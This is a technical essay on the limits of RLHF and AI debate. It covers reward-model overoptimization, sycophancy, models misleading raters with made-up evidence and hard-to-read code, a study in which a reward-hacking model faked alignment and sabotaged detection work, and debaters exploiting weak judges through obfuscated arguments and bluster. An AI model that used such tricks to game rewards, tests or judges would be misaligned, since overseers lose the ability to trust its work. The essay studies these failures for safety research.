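| The reward model stays accurate on the answers the policy comes to give | A policy that finds overrated answers | Training |
| The KL penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate | A policy that finds overrated answers close to the reference model; a developer who wants high scores | Training and selection |
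| Good behaviour in training is not a by-product of gaming, and it carries over to use | A policy that earns reward by gaming; a model that understands its training | Training, possibly strategic |
| A single score can represent what raters prefer | Nothing | None |

The single-score premise is often false. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that people's preferences can be circular, so that they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and that raters differ from one another in ways that pairwise choices can't reveal. Suppose 60% of raters like short answers and 40% like detailed ones. With a small β, everyone gets short answers. This leaves the minority worse off, but optimization doesn't push against the premise. Training the policy can't make raters' preferences more circular or more divided, and no part of the process scores higher because they are. Optimization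 does push against the other four premises.

### Overoptimization

Researchers have tested the premise about new answers more carefully than the others. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI wanted to track true quality as they trained a policy against an imperfect reward model. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3-style policies against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

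They used two methods of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the policy itself doesn't change. It writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy step by step. With either method the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these formulas fit the gold score:

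- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty. (Raheja and Pochhi's survey prints the law for reinforcement learning as a multiple of √KL minus a multiple of KL. That is the best-of-n shape, and the original has the logarithm.)

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for illustration, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. For this method the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about n = 147. The gain disappears entirely at a divergence of 16, or about 24 million samples. With the same constants, the formula for reinforcement learning peaks at a divergence of about 400. The fitted constants differ between the methods, so this comparison isn't fair, but the experiments did show that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence to produce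 the same improvement or damage. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

The team chose the form of the best-of-n law after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the law's prediction held. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, also in 2022, found that more capable agents did exploit misspecified rewards more, so the effect of scale remains unclear.

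If the proxies' errors had been independent bell-curve noise, as in regressional Goodhart, the gold score would not have fallen, so their errors must have been larger or more systematic among high-scoring answers. The experiment couldn't detect mistakes by raters, because the gold model defined what was good. It tests only the reward model, with language models that are now several generations old.

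Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, drops the reward model but keeps the premise. It solves the tilt formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels Z, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons. The policy then has to generalize from the raters' comparisons to new answers, as the reward model did. Raheja and Pochhi report that DPO shows the same pattern of overoptimization, even before training has gone through the data once.

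### Which errors grow

The tilt also predicts which features of a model's answers will become more common. Under weak optimization, the average of any feature changes by approximately its covariance with the reward, divided by β. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to score higher. In Gans's example with β = 0.1, the formula predicts that the bad answer gains 1.8 percentage points, which matches the exact result. An answer gains probability whenever it scores above the average of the alternatives, even if a better answer scores higher.

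Sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated belief whether or not it is true, follows this rule. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that the direction of change depends on the covariance between agreement and reward under the starting policy. Training therefore makes agreement more common if answers that endorse the user's belief score higher on average than answers that don't. For example, if 40% of answers agree with the user and score 0.2 higher on average, the rule predicts that about 50% will agree after training with β = 0.5. The paper also derives when a bias in raters' choices produces such a gap. In its computational experiments, gaps were common and behaviour drifted in every configuration.

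Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, used the covariance rule to forecast the effects of editing a reward model. They made altered copies of a reward model that gave more or less reward for headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. For each copy, they scored answers from the current policy with the old and new reward models, then computed the covariance of each feature with the change in score. They fixed all their forecasts before starting 54 training runs on a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. Under a rule set beforehand, they excluded two of the eight altered models because answers under them kept growing to the length limit. For the other six, the forecasts got the direction right in all 20 cases where they were consistent across starting points, and explained 82% of the size of the changes after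 200 steps.

A simpler forecast, which used only the change in how much the reward model rewarded each listed feature, explained 50% of the change. It failed mainly on length, where it explained 7%, compared with 84% for the covariance forecast. Answers with more headers may also be longer, so a reward model that rewards headers more can end up rewarding length too. A developer who reads a list of the features the reward model rewards will miss such side effects.

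The team also forecast the gap between the reward model's score and the score of two stronger judges, which measures how much undeserved reward the policy gets. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six altered models almost correctly (a rank correlation of 0.94), but by step 200 the order had largely reversed (−0.77). The reversal seems to come from how far the policy moves, since it moved furthest when the reward model rewarded headers less, but this analysis was exploratory. The effects of optimizing against a reward model are therefore quite predictable while the policy has moved only a short distance, at least for this one small model, and much less predictable once it has moved further.

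Overoptimization can also go unnoticed when performance really does improve. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot's control program to open the middle drawer, using Robometer, a reward model that judges from camera images whether a robot has carried out an instruction. Before training, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer was open raised success by 13.9 points and hardly changed wrong-drawer failures.

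Most of the robot's failures made little progress and scored low, but opening the wrong drawer scored well above them. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. A developer who checked the reward model's overall accuracy and the robot's success rate would have seen nothing wrong. On a real robot arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training against Robometer, and to 10.0% after training on the simulator's record. Luo and his co-authors then used the rule to predict, before any training on a stacking task, which one of three arrangements of cubes would go wrong. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise them in the other two.

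### What the KL penalty can promise

Developers add the KL penalty because they expect the reward model to be accurate near the reference model. But the penalty depends only on how probable an answer was under the reference model, not on whether the reward model scores it correctly. Moving a policy entirely onto an answer that the reference model gives 2% of the time adds ln 50, or about 3.9, to the KL divergence, compared with about 13.8 for an answer it gives once in a million times. If the reference model already gives answers that the reward model overrates fairly often, the policy can move to them while incurring only a small penalty.

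In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, changing the strength of the penalty changed how far the policy moved from the starting policy, but not its gold score at a given distance. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the OpenAI team warned that this might depend on their settings. In the drawer experiments, the policies that learned to open the wrong drawer moved about as far from the starting policy as those that didn't.

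Real training also moves the policy less than the tilt implies. In their forecasting experiments, Wang and colleagues found that varying β did not change the policy's initial response. The response later levelled off at about half of what the formula implies, as if an additional penalty were limiting it. This shortfall gives some extra protection, but they found no such penalty when the reward model gave less reward for a feature instead of more.

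*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the clearest limit on the KL penalty. It models the reward as true quality plus an error. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Then for any average reward, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches that reward within that budget while its true quality stays about the same as the reference model's.

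A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward model's error is independent of quality and exceeds t with probability 1/t², for t of at least 1. A policy behaves like the reference model 99% of the time, and 1% of the time it gives an answer whose error exceeds 1,000. Those answers have an average error of 2,000, so the average reward rises by about 20, but their quality is only average because error and quality are independent. The KL divergence is at most 0.01 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.14. If the policy instead gives an answer with an error above a million once in 100,000 times, the reward again rises by about 20, but the divergence is below 0.0003, so the KL penalty is tiny. If large errors are exponentially rare, so that the probability of an error above t is e^(−t), raising the reward by 10 in this way requires a KL divergence of about 10, however large the errors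 the policy selects.

Kwa and his co-authors also prove that relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit if the reward model's errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that they become rarer at least exponentially fast as they get larger. When they measured existing reward models, the tails looked light, and a developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the score. But Gans's three rewards are bounded too, and his policy still goes wrong, because the irrelevant feature is highest for the worst answer. The proof assumes independence, and the falling gold scores of 2022 suggest that reward models' errors are not independent of quality.

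Developers also add selection pressure when they choose β. If they compare settings by the reward model's score, a smaller β will always look better, as in the table above.

### When raters approve of wrong answers

So far this section has treated the raters' judgments as correct by definition. If raters prefer answers that only look good, a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will pass that preference on to the policy, and optimizing for high ratings will favor answers that convince raters.

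In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human raters, who had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a correct program. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure the raters' mistakes. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing the raters but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs.

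The models had learned to make mistakes that were hard to notice. On the questions, they made up or selected evidence and argued consistently for the wrong answer. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests a rater might try but failed on other inputs. The reward signal favoured whatever raters accepted, and when a task is too hard for a model to do correctly, it is easier for training to make its wrong answers more convincing than to make them correct.

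The best reply to this finding is that the raters had little time, and more careful ones would have caught more of the errors. That reply works well for tasks that a person can check with enough effort, but less well as models take on work that experts need days to assess. In both cases, training rewards the policy for exactly the errors that raters don't find with the time and tools they have.

### What a model learns from gaming

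A model that games its reward does bad work on the tasks it games, but the premise about carry-over concerns its behaviour elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They took a pretrained language model, told it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, and trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments used in Anthropic's own training. One trick was to end the program early with an exit code that the testing software treats as success.

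The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to these tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers had it work as a coding agent on a project to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Training had rewarded only the cheating. The other misbehavior emerged with it, probably because text in which someone cheats at a task often describes a person who is dishonest in other ways.

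Anthropic's researchers then gave the model ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-style prompts. The model behaved well on chat-style tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent, so a developer who ran only the chat tests would have passed it. The premise that optimization pushes against failed here because safety training rewarded good behaviour in chats and had no effect on behaviour that its prompts didn't cover.

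Three remedies worked. The first was to prevent the model from cheating, and the second was to use more varied prompts in safety training. The third, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model then cheated more than 99% of the time, but misalignment on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. Apparently, the misalignment depended more on how the model interpreted the cheating than on the cheating itself. Inoculation protects the premise that behaviour learned in training carries over safely, but it doesn't improve the programs, which still only appear to work.

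The researchers had told the model how to cheat and chosen environments where cheating was possible, so the experiment shows that cheating can happen, not how often it does. The cheating required only training pressure, but a model that understands its training could also work against this premise strategically, for example by avoiding certain actions so that training never reinforces them (exploration hacking).

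### Replacing one premise with another

Developers can collect new comparisons on the answers the policy now gives and retrain the reward model on them. This directly addresses the problem of unfamiliar answers, as the ring positions in KataGo's training did, with similar limits. The reward model no longer has to be accurate about answers it has never seen, but raters have to recognize the new errors, and retraining has to keep up with the policy.

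Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, say that retraining the whole reward model at every round costs too much. Their alternative updates only a small part of the reward model at each step and gives it the policy's internal activations as an additional input. The method improved the policy's win rate on a standard chat benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0%. But it uses no new human labels. For each prompt, it creates a new comparison in which the answer that the reward model scores highest is the winner and the one it scores lowest is the loser. An overrated answer would therefore enter the new data as a winner, so this procedure can't by itself correct the errors that a policy gains from most.

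Training a better reward model on more data has given more encouraging results. In the forecasting experiments, Wang and colleagues also replaced their original reward model with three stronger ones. Each time, the unearned part of the reward fell and the stronger judges' scores rose, and the order of the three stayed the same to the end. Developers can also repair individual errors, but only after someone has found them. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from increasing. In the robot experiments, Luo and colleagues edited the images so that objects the instruction didn't mention were back in their original places before Robometer scored them. This removed the extra wrong-drawer failures and raised success by 14.1 points.

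Another reply is to stop training before the gold score falls. This needs some measure of true quality, because the reward model's own score keeps going up. Fresh raters or a stronger judge can supply one, but developers must then assume that this measure is sound. Keeping the version that does best on it puts only mild selection pressure on the measure. Choosing the best of 40 saved versions applies about 5 bits of optimization, far less than training does. More seriously, the damage may not show up in time. The robot's success rate was still rising while wrong-drawer failures grew, and a ranking of reward models after 30 steps was nearly the reverse of the ranking after 200.

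For some tasks, developers can replace raters with a program that, for example, checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs unit tests on code. Persuasive writing cannot make a wrong answer pass such a check. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) objects that these checks are narrow. A correct final answer earns the same reward whether the model reasoned its way there or guessed and invented the working, and an agent with access to the tests may rewrite them. The coding environments in Anthropic's study also used checkable rewards, and the model passed the checks without doing the tasks.

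So instead of assuming that raters judge well, developers assume that the tests capture what they want and that the policy can't pass them in some other way. Optimization pushes against both assumptions. Developers can do a good deal to protect the second, for instance by running hidden tests on a machine that the policy can't reach, so that safety no longer depends on the policy leaving the tests alone. It is harder to make sure that the tests cover everything the developer wants. In the drawer experiment, the simulator's record showed reliably whether the middle drawer was open, and training on it raised success more than training against Robometer did. But the record didn't cover the other drawers, and the share of all runs in which the robot opened a wrong drawer, with or without opening the middle one, rose by 5.0 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 9.6). That share hardly changed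 when training began from a different starting policy.

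## Why should the honest side win an AI debate?

Researchers developed debate for work that raters can't assess and no program can test. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a company's software. A second system reviews the change and claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function through that input and defends the result. The reviewer objects to one step, a call to a library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the company runs a different version of the library. A judge can quickly check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

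Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than sustaining one. An honest opponent needs to find only one flaw in a false story, so a liar has to defend every part of it.

### One path through the tree

One could work out who is winning a game of Go by examining every move, every reply and so on, but with ten reasonable moves at each turn, there are 10²⁰ ways to play the next 20 moves. A single game between two excellent players follows only one of them, yet its result is good evidence of who was ahead, because each player avoids losing moves. Debate relies on the same idea, with arguments and counterarguments in place of moves.

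Complexity theory makes the idea precise. Suppose the judge is efficient, meaning its working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can settle the problems in the class NP with one advisor, who can write out a proof for it to check. With two opposing debaters who play perfectly, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, a probably much larger class containing whatever a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time.

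The honest side can win because any PSPACE problem has an equivalent statement of the form "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that ...", ending in a condition that is easy to check. The debater who defends the statement chooses x₁, x₃ and so on, and the opponent chooses x₂, x₄ and so on. The judge then checks the condition once, for the values they chose. If the statement is true, the defender always has a choice that keeps it true, and if it is false, the opponent always has a choice that keeps it false.

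The theorem's main idealization is perfect play, since finding the right choice may take an exponential amount of computing. It also assumes that the judge always gets the last step right. Irving and his co-authors acknowledged that their theory left out many important considerations. They had run only a basic experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, and they warned that training could be unsafe even if its end point was safe.

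*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed part of the idealization with protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, so the protocols lose the advantage of following a single path.

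### Six premises

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out what else has to be true. It outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. The system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The argument rests on four claims: the agent has become good at the debate game, being good at the game implies that it is mostly honest, it will not become significantly less honest in deployment, and the deployment context tolerates some errors.

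The sketch also states these claims more exactly. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, meaning neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. With continued training, the error rate in use will not exceed a somewhat larger ε. At that error rate, the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes. "Honest" here just means giving correct answers.

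Supporting these four claims takes two further premises, one about the judge and one about the cost of honest play.

| Premise | What gains if it is false | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is right about the smallest disputed step | A debater that steers toward steps the judge gets wrong | Training |
| An honest winning strategy exists at a cost comparable to the liar's | A debater whose false arguments cost too much to refute | Training |
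| Training finds that strategy | Usually nothing; possibly a model that avoids certain strategies so that training never reinforces them | None, possibly strategic |
| Winning debates makes a model honest | A debater that wins by bluster; a debater with a further aim | Training, possibly strategic |
| Honesty persists in use | Nothing, if the questions merely change; a model that behaves well only in training | None, possibly strategic |
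| The setting tolerates some errors | A model that chooses where to err; developers who want to use the system more widely | Selection, possibly strategic |

Training a debater can find the judge's errors, just as training against a reward model finds the reward model's errors. Even if the judge is wrong about only 1% of simple questions, a debater that has learned which ones can build its case on them. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, so they worry about systematic ones, such as those caused by bias or emotion. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) separates style from content by generating debate turns with the same evidence, claims and conclusion in different styles. If the verdict changes with the style, the judge is responding to something other than the facts.

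### A thousand steps and one flaw

Even a judge who never errs can't make a debate work if nobody can find the disputed step. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found this problem while testing debates between people on physics questions. They chose judges who had passed a test of attention and reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they would find the debates hard to judge unaided.

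*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes several loopholes that the two researchers closed. For example, dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Cross-examination fixed this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. (In theory, cross-examination also extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.) But Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for "obfuscated arguments", which contain a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

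Suppose a debater defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps. The conclusion depends on every step, and exactly one is wrong. Both debaters know that the answer is false, perhaps from experience with similar problems, but neither knows which step is wrong. If the judge has time to check only ten steps, ten chosen at random will include the wrong one 1% of the time.

Having the debaters zoom in doesn't help if the honest debater can't tell where the flaw is. Ten halvings reduce an argument of about 1,000 steps to a single step. An honest debater who could always tell which half contained the flaw would win every time, but one who has to guess at each halving will end on the flaw in only about one debate in 1,000.

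Suppose instead that the answer is true and all 1,000 steps are right, but a dishonest critic insists that there is a mistake. The judge again hears one debater vouch for the argument while the other doubts it but can't name a faulty step. Any ten steps the judge checks will be correct, but ten checked steps would also all be correct 99% of the time when the argument has its one flaw. An initially undecided judge should therefore move from 50% confidence in the argument to about 50.3%, and would have to check 889 steps to reach 90%. Liars will win with obfuscated arguments if the judge accepts every argument in which the critic can't point to an error, and honest debaters with long arguments will lose if the judge rejects them all.

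Such arguments are easy to construct, at least in formal logic. In Barnes and Christiano's method, a liar defends a false claim F by choosing a statement A that neither debater can settle, then asserting "A" and "if A, then F". (In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.) Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false, but neither debater can tell which without settling A. The liar can then split each assertion X in the same way, using another unsettled statement B, into "if B, then X" and "if (if B, then X), then X". If X is true, both parts are true. If X is false, exactly one part is false, and which one depends on B. Ten rounds of splitting, counting the first, produce 1,024 assertions, only one of them false.

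A judge might become suspicious of arguments like this. Barnes and Christiano suspected that this would happen in a similar example, in which a liar denies that a large number has factors by claiming that there are none in each of many ranges. But they believed that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all of their physics questions, and that these looked like honest ones. The honest arguments were also long. Two that they wrote out had around 30 claims each with less than half the argument filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim for the honest side to win. An expert may know the answer from having solved many similar problems, but an argument that a layperson can follow has to be longer and use reasoning that the expert never needed.

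The difficulty of checking a given step may be mathematically fixed, but the debater chooses which steps to use, as an attacker chooses which RSA key to attack. Training rewards choices that win, so it pushes against the premise that arguing honestly takes about as much effort as lying.

Some arguments don't have this problem. If an argument's conclusion fails only when at least 200 of its 1,000 steps are wrong, checking ten random steps will find an error in a failed argument about 89% of the time.

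### Letting the critic give odds

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that a critic can win without finding the flaw in an argument. The prover makes the argument, and the critic, called the estimator, only estimates the probability that each part is true.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw with that probability agrees with her answer.
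2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A computer draws answers to the subclaims from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the current claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob gets the opposite of her reward.
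5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the next round begins with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of Bob's probabilities for subclaims.

Suppose Alice makes a true claim, which holds if at least two of three pieces of evidence are true, and Bob dishonestly gives it a probability of 30%. Alice says this is too low. If Bob then gives each piece of evidence a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, his own numbers imply 97% for the claim, and Alice gains 0.67 times the stakes on average. To stay consistent with his 30%, Bob has to give each piece only about 36%. Alice then picks a piece she knows is true, and Bob has the same problem at higher stakes. If he keeps lying, the human judge at the end will expose him.

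Now suppose Alice lies, using the recipe with 1,024 assertions. Bob gives her false claim a probability of 0%. She splits it into two parts, and he says that exactly one is false, with either equally likely, which is consistent with his 0% for the whole claim. Alice picks one part, now rated at 50%, and splits it again. Bob rates each of the new parts at 75%, because there is an even chance that both are true and otherwise one of them is false. When she reaches a single assertion, he rates it at 99.9%. His probabilities have been consistent throughout, and Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't tell whether any of them is too high or too low. On average she earns nothing from the rounds.

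The paper proves that this works in general. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob of comparable size who prevents her from profiting, on average, from wrong answers. But the bound on Bob's size contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if Alice makes few subclaims per round.

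### What stability excludes

Bob can use the same odds against an honest Alice. Suppose all 1,024 assertions are true, and Bob again gives the claim 0% and raises his odds step by step to 99.9% at the bottom. He is completely wrong about the claim, but by the last round Alice can only win on an error of about one in 1,000. The protocol compensates by raising the stakes each round, but how far it must raise them depends on how delicate the argument is.

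A measure called ρ-stability expresses this. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The breakdown of a claim is ρ-stable if the answer to the whole claim is then wrong with probability at most ρε. If a claim needs all of its q subclaims, the errors can add up, so ρ = q, which is the worst case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of the published studies support. For the claim that most studies support it, ρ is 4 however many studies there are, because a quarter of the favourable ones would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

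With d rounds, a developer needs on the order of ρᵈ debates before training gets a useful signal. The chain of 1,024 assertions would need about 1,000 debates, which is no better than checking every assertion. If each claim instead rests on three true subclaims and survives when any two of them hold, ρ is 1.5. Ten rounds then require on the order of 58 debates, even though the full tree has 59,049 claims at the bottom.

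A lying Alice can choose arguments that violate the stability assumption, since she decides how to break a claim down, but this doesn't help her because the proof that Bob can stop her doesn't assume stability. A lying Bob can't choose Alice's arguments, though he would gain if an honest Alice had only unstable ones. The protocol would then reject a true answer rather than accept a false one, and a developer could notice because Alice's average reward would fall below a known threshold. Optimization therefore doesn't push against stability as a safety premise. But debate is less useful when stability fails, and a developer who needs answers may be tempted to go back to a protocol that accepts unstable arguments.

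*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented an earlier version of the protocol, and Barnes commented on it. She admired the formal work but thought it should change few minds about obfuscated arguments. She had always thought the difficulty was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. In her view, the protocol didn't solve the 2020 examples, and its stability condition excluded every argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the AISI sketch, expected most people who knew of the problem to find the result significant, because it shows that obfuscation can stop true answers from winning but doesn't let false ones win.

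The disagreement is about how many important questions have stable arguments, not about what the theorem says. Nobody has measured how many do, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say that their work leaves the question unresolved. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. The paper suggests using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for claims that many uncertain observations support.

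Another commenter asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the method needs Bob to know what Alice knows, for example because they are the same model and Bob can see her reasoning. Optimization pushes against this condition, because a lying Alice benefits from knowing anything Bob doesn't. The proof meets the condition by constructing Bob from many calls to Alice's own strategy. But nobody could carry out that construction, because each step uses true answers that would take exponential computation to obtain. The proof therefore shows that a good Bob exists, but training would still have to find him.

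The theorem was wrong in an early version because that version defined stability by conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. The theorem holds only on average over questions, so a judge can still be wrong about any particular one.

### Experiments with trained debaters

Early experiments measured whether hearing a debate made a judge more accurate, without training the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. In 2022, short debates between people about the meaning of long passages did not significantly improve accuracy. In 2023, debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and Kenton and other colleagues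 got mixed results when the debaters and judge had the same information. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report that training models to debate made judges more accurate. But it assigned each debater a side to defend, and that side was wrong half the time, so it could not test whether training leads a model to choose the right answer.

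In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. On code, logic and mathematics problems, debate did better only when the weak judge was above a certain level of ability.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results. In the baseline, the model played Alice and wrote a solution. The judge voted eight times on whether it was right, and Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a critique for the judge to read. Bob's reward was the share of votes against Alice.

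In the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, much as the gold score did in the OpenAI experiments on reward models. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. Some of this stability may come from slower training, since the team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only about half of each batch to train Alice.

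Optimization still led Bob to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of critiques, Bob's critiques grew long, he won on almost every problem and accuracy collapsed. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that even with the limit Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. They add that the limit may also keep him from explaining a subtle mistake. The DeepMind team thinks that a debater will probably hack the judge unless developers restrict the players in some way. Kenton and colleagues say that in a similar experiment another team's critic also learned to win with spurious objections, although the solutions became more accurate.

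Longer debates seem to help. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, training exploited it sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* found the same tendency without any training. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini write several arguments and kept the ones that did best with weaker judges. Choosing the best of ten raised accuracy by 20% to 40%. Optimizing the critic as well as the proposer made no measurable difference, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from having any critique at all. But choosing the best of ten is only about 3.3 bits of selection, and in DeepMind's experiments the problem with the critic appeared under training.

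Prover-estimator debate has had one small trial. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as prover and estimator on questions about long passages. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for human judgment. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to the stronger models' verdicts, and updated the prover by reinforcement learning every fifth iteration.

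Neither role learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate its probabilities were all near 50%. The prover's average reward was near zero or negative, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale, because incentives that favour honesty in theory don't ensure that training will produce honest play.

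Their evidence doesn't establish the structural part. The prover's KL divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat, so training hardly changed it, and the trial can't show what optimization would do. The debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments. They list the small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. The trial does show that the estimator's task is hard to learn. The estimator failed to become reliable even with labels for individual subclaims, which developers wouldn't have for the questions debate is meant to settle. That failure counts against the premise that training finds the honest strategy, but it doesn't make the premise a loaded one, because nothing in the trial gained from the failure.

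### From winning to honesty in use

DeepMind's debates reward Bob for winning, whether or not what he writes is true. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this because a developer would keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a lawyer who has to argue the case whether or not the client is guilty. But one network plays both roles, so training also strengthens Bob's habits in the network that writes Alice's answers. The accuracy results suggest that this didn't make Alice's mathematics less accurate, but they can't show whether Bob's bluster would appear elsewhere, as cheating did in Anthropic's experiments on reward hacking.

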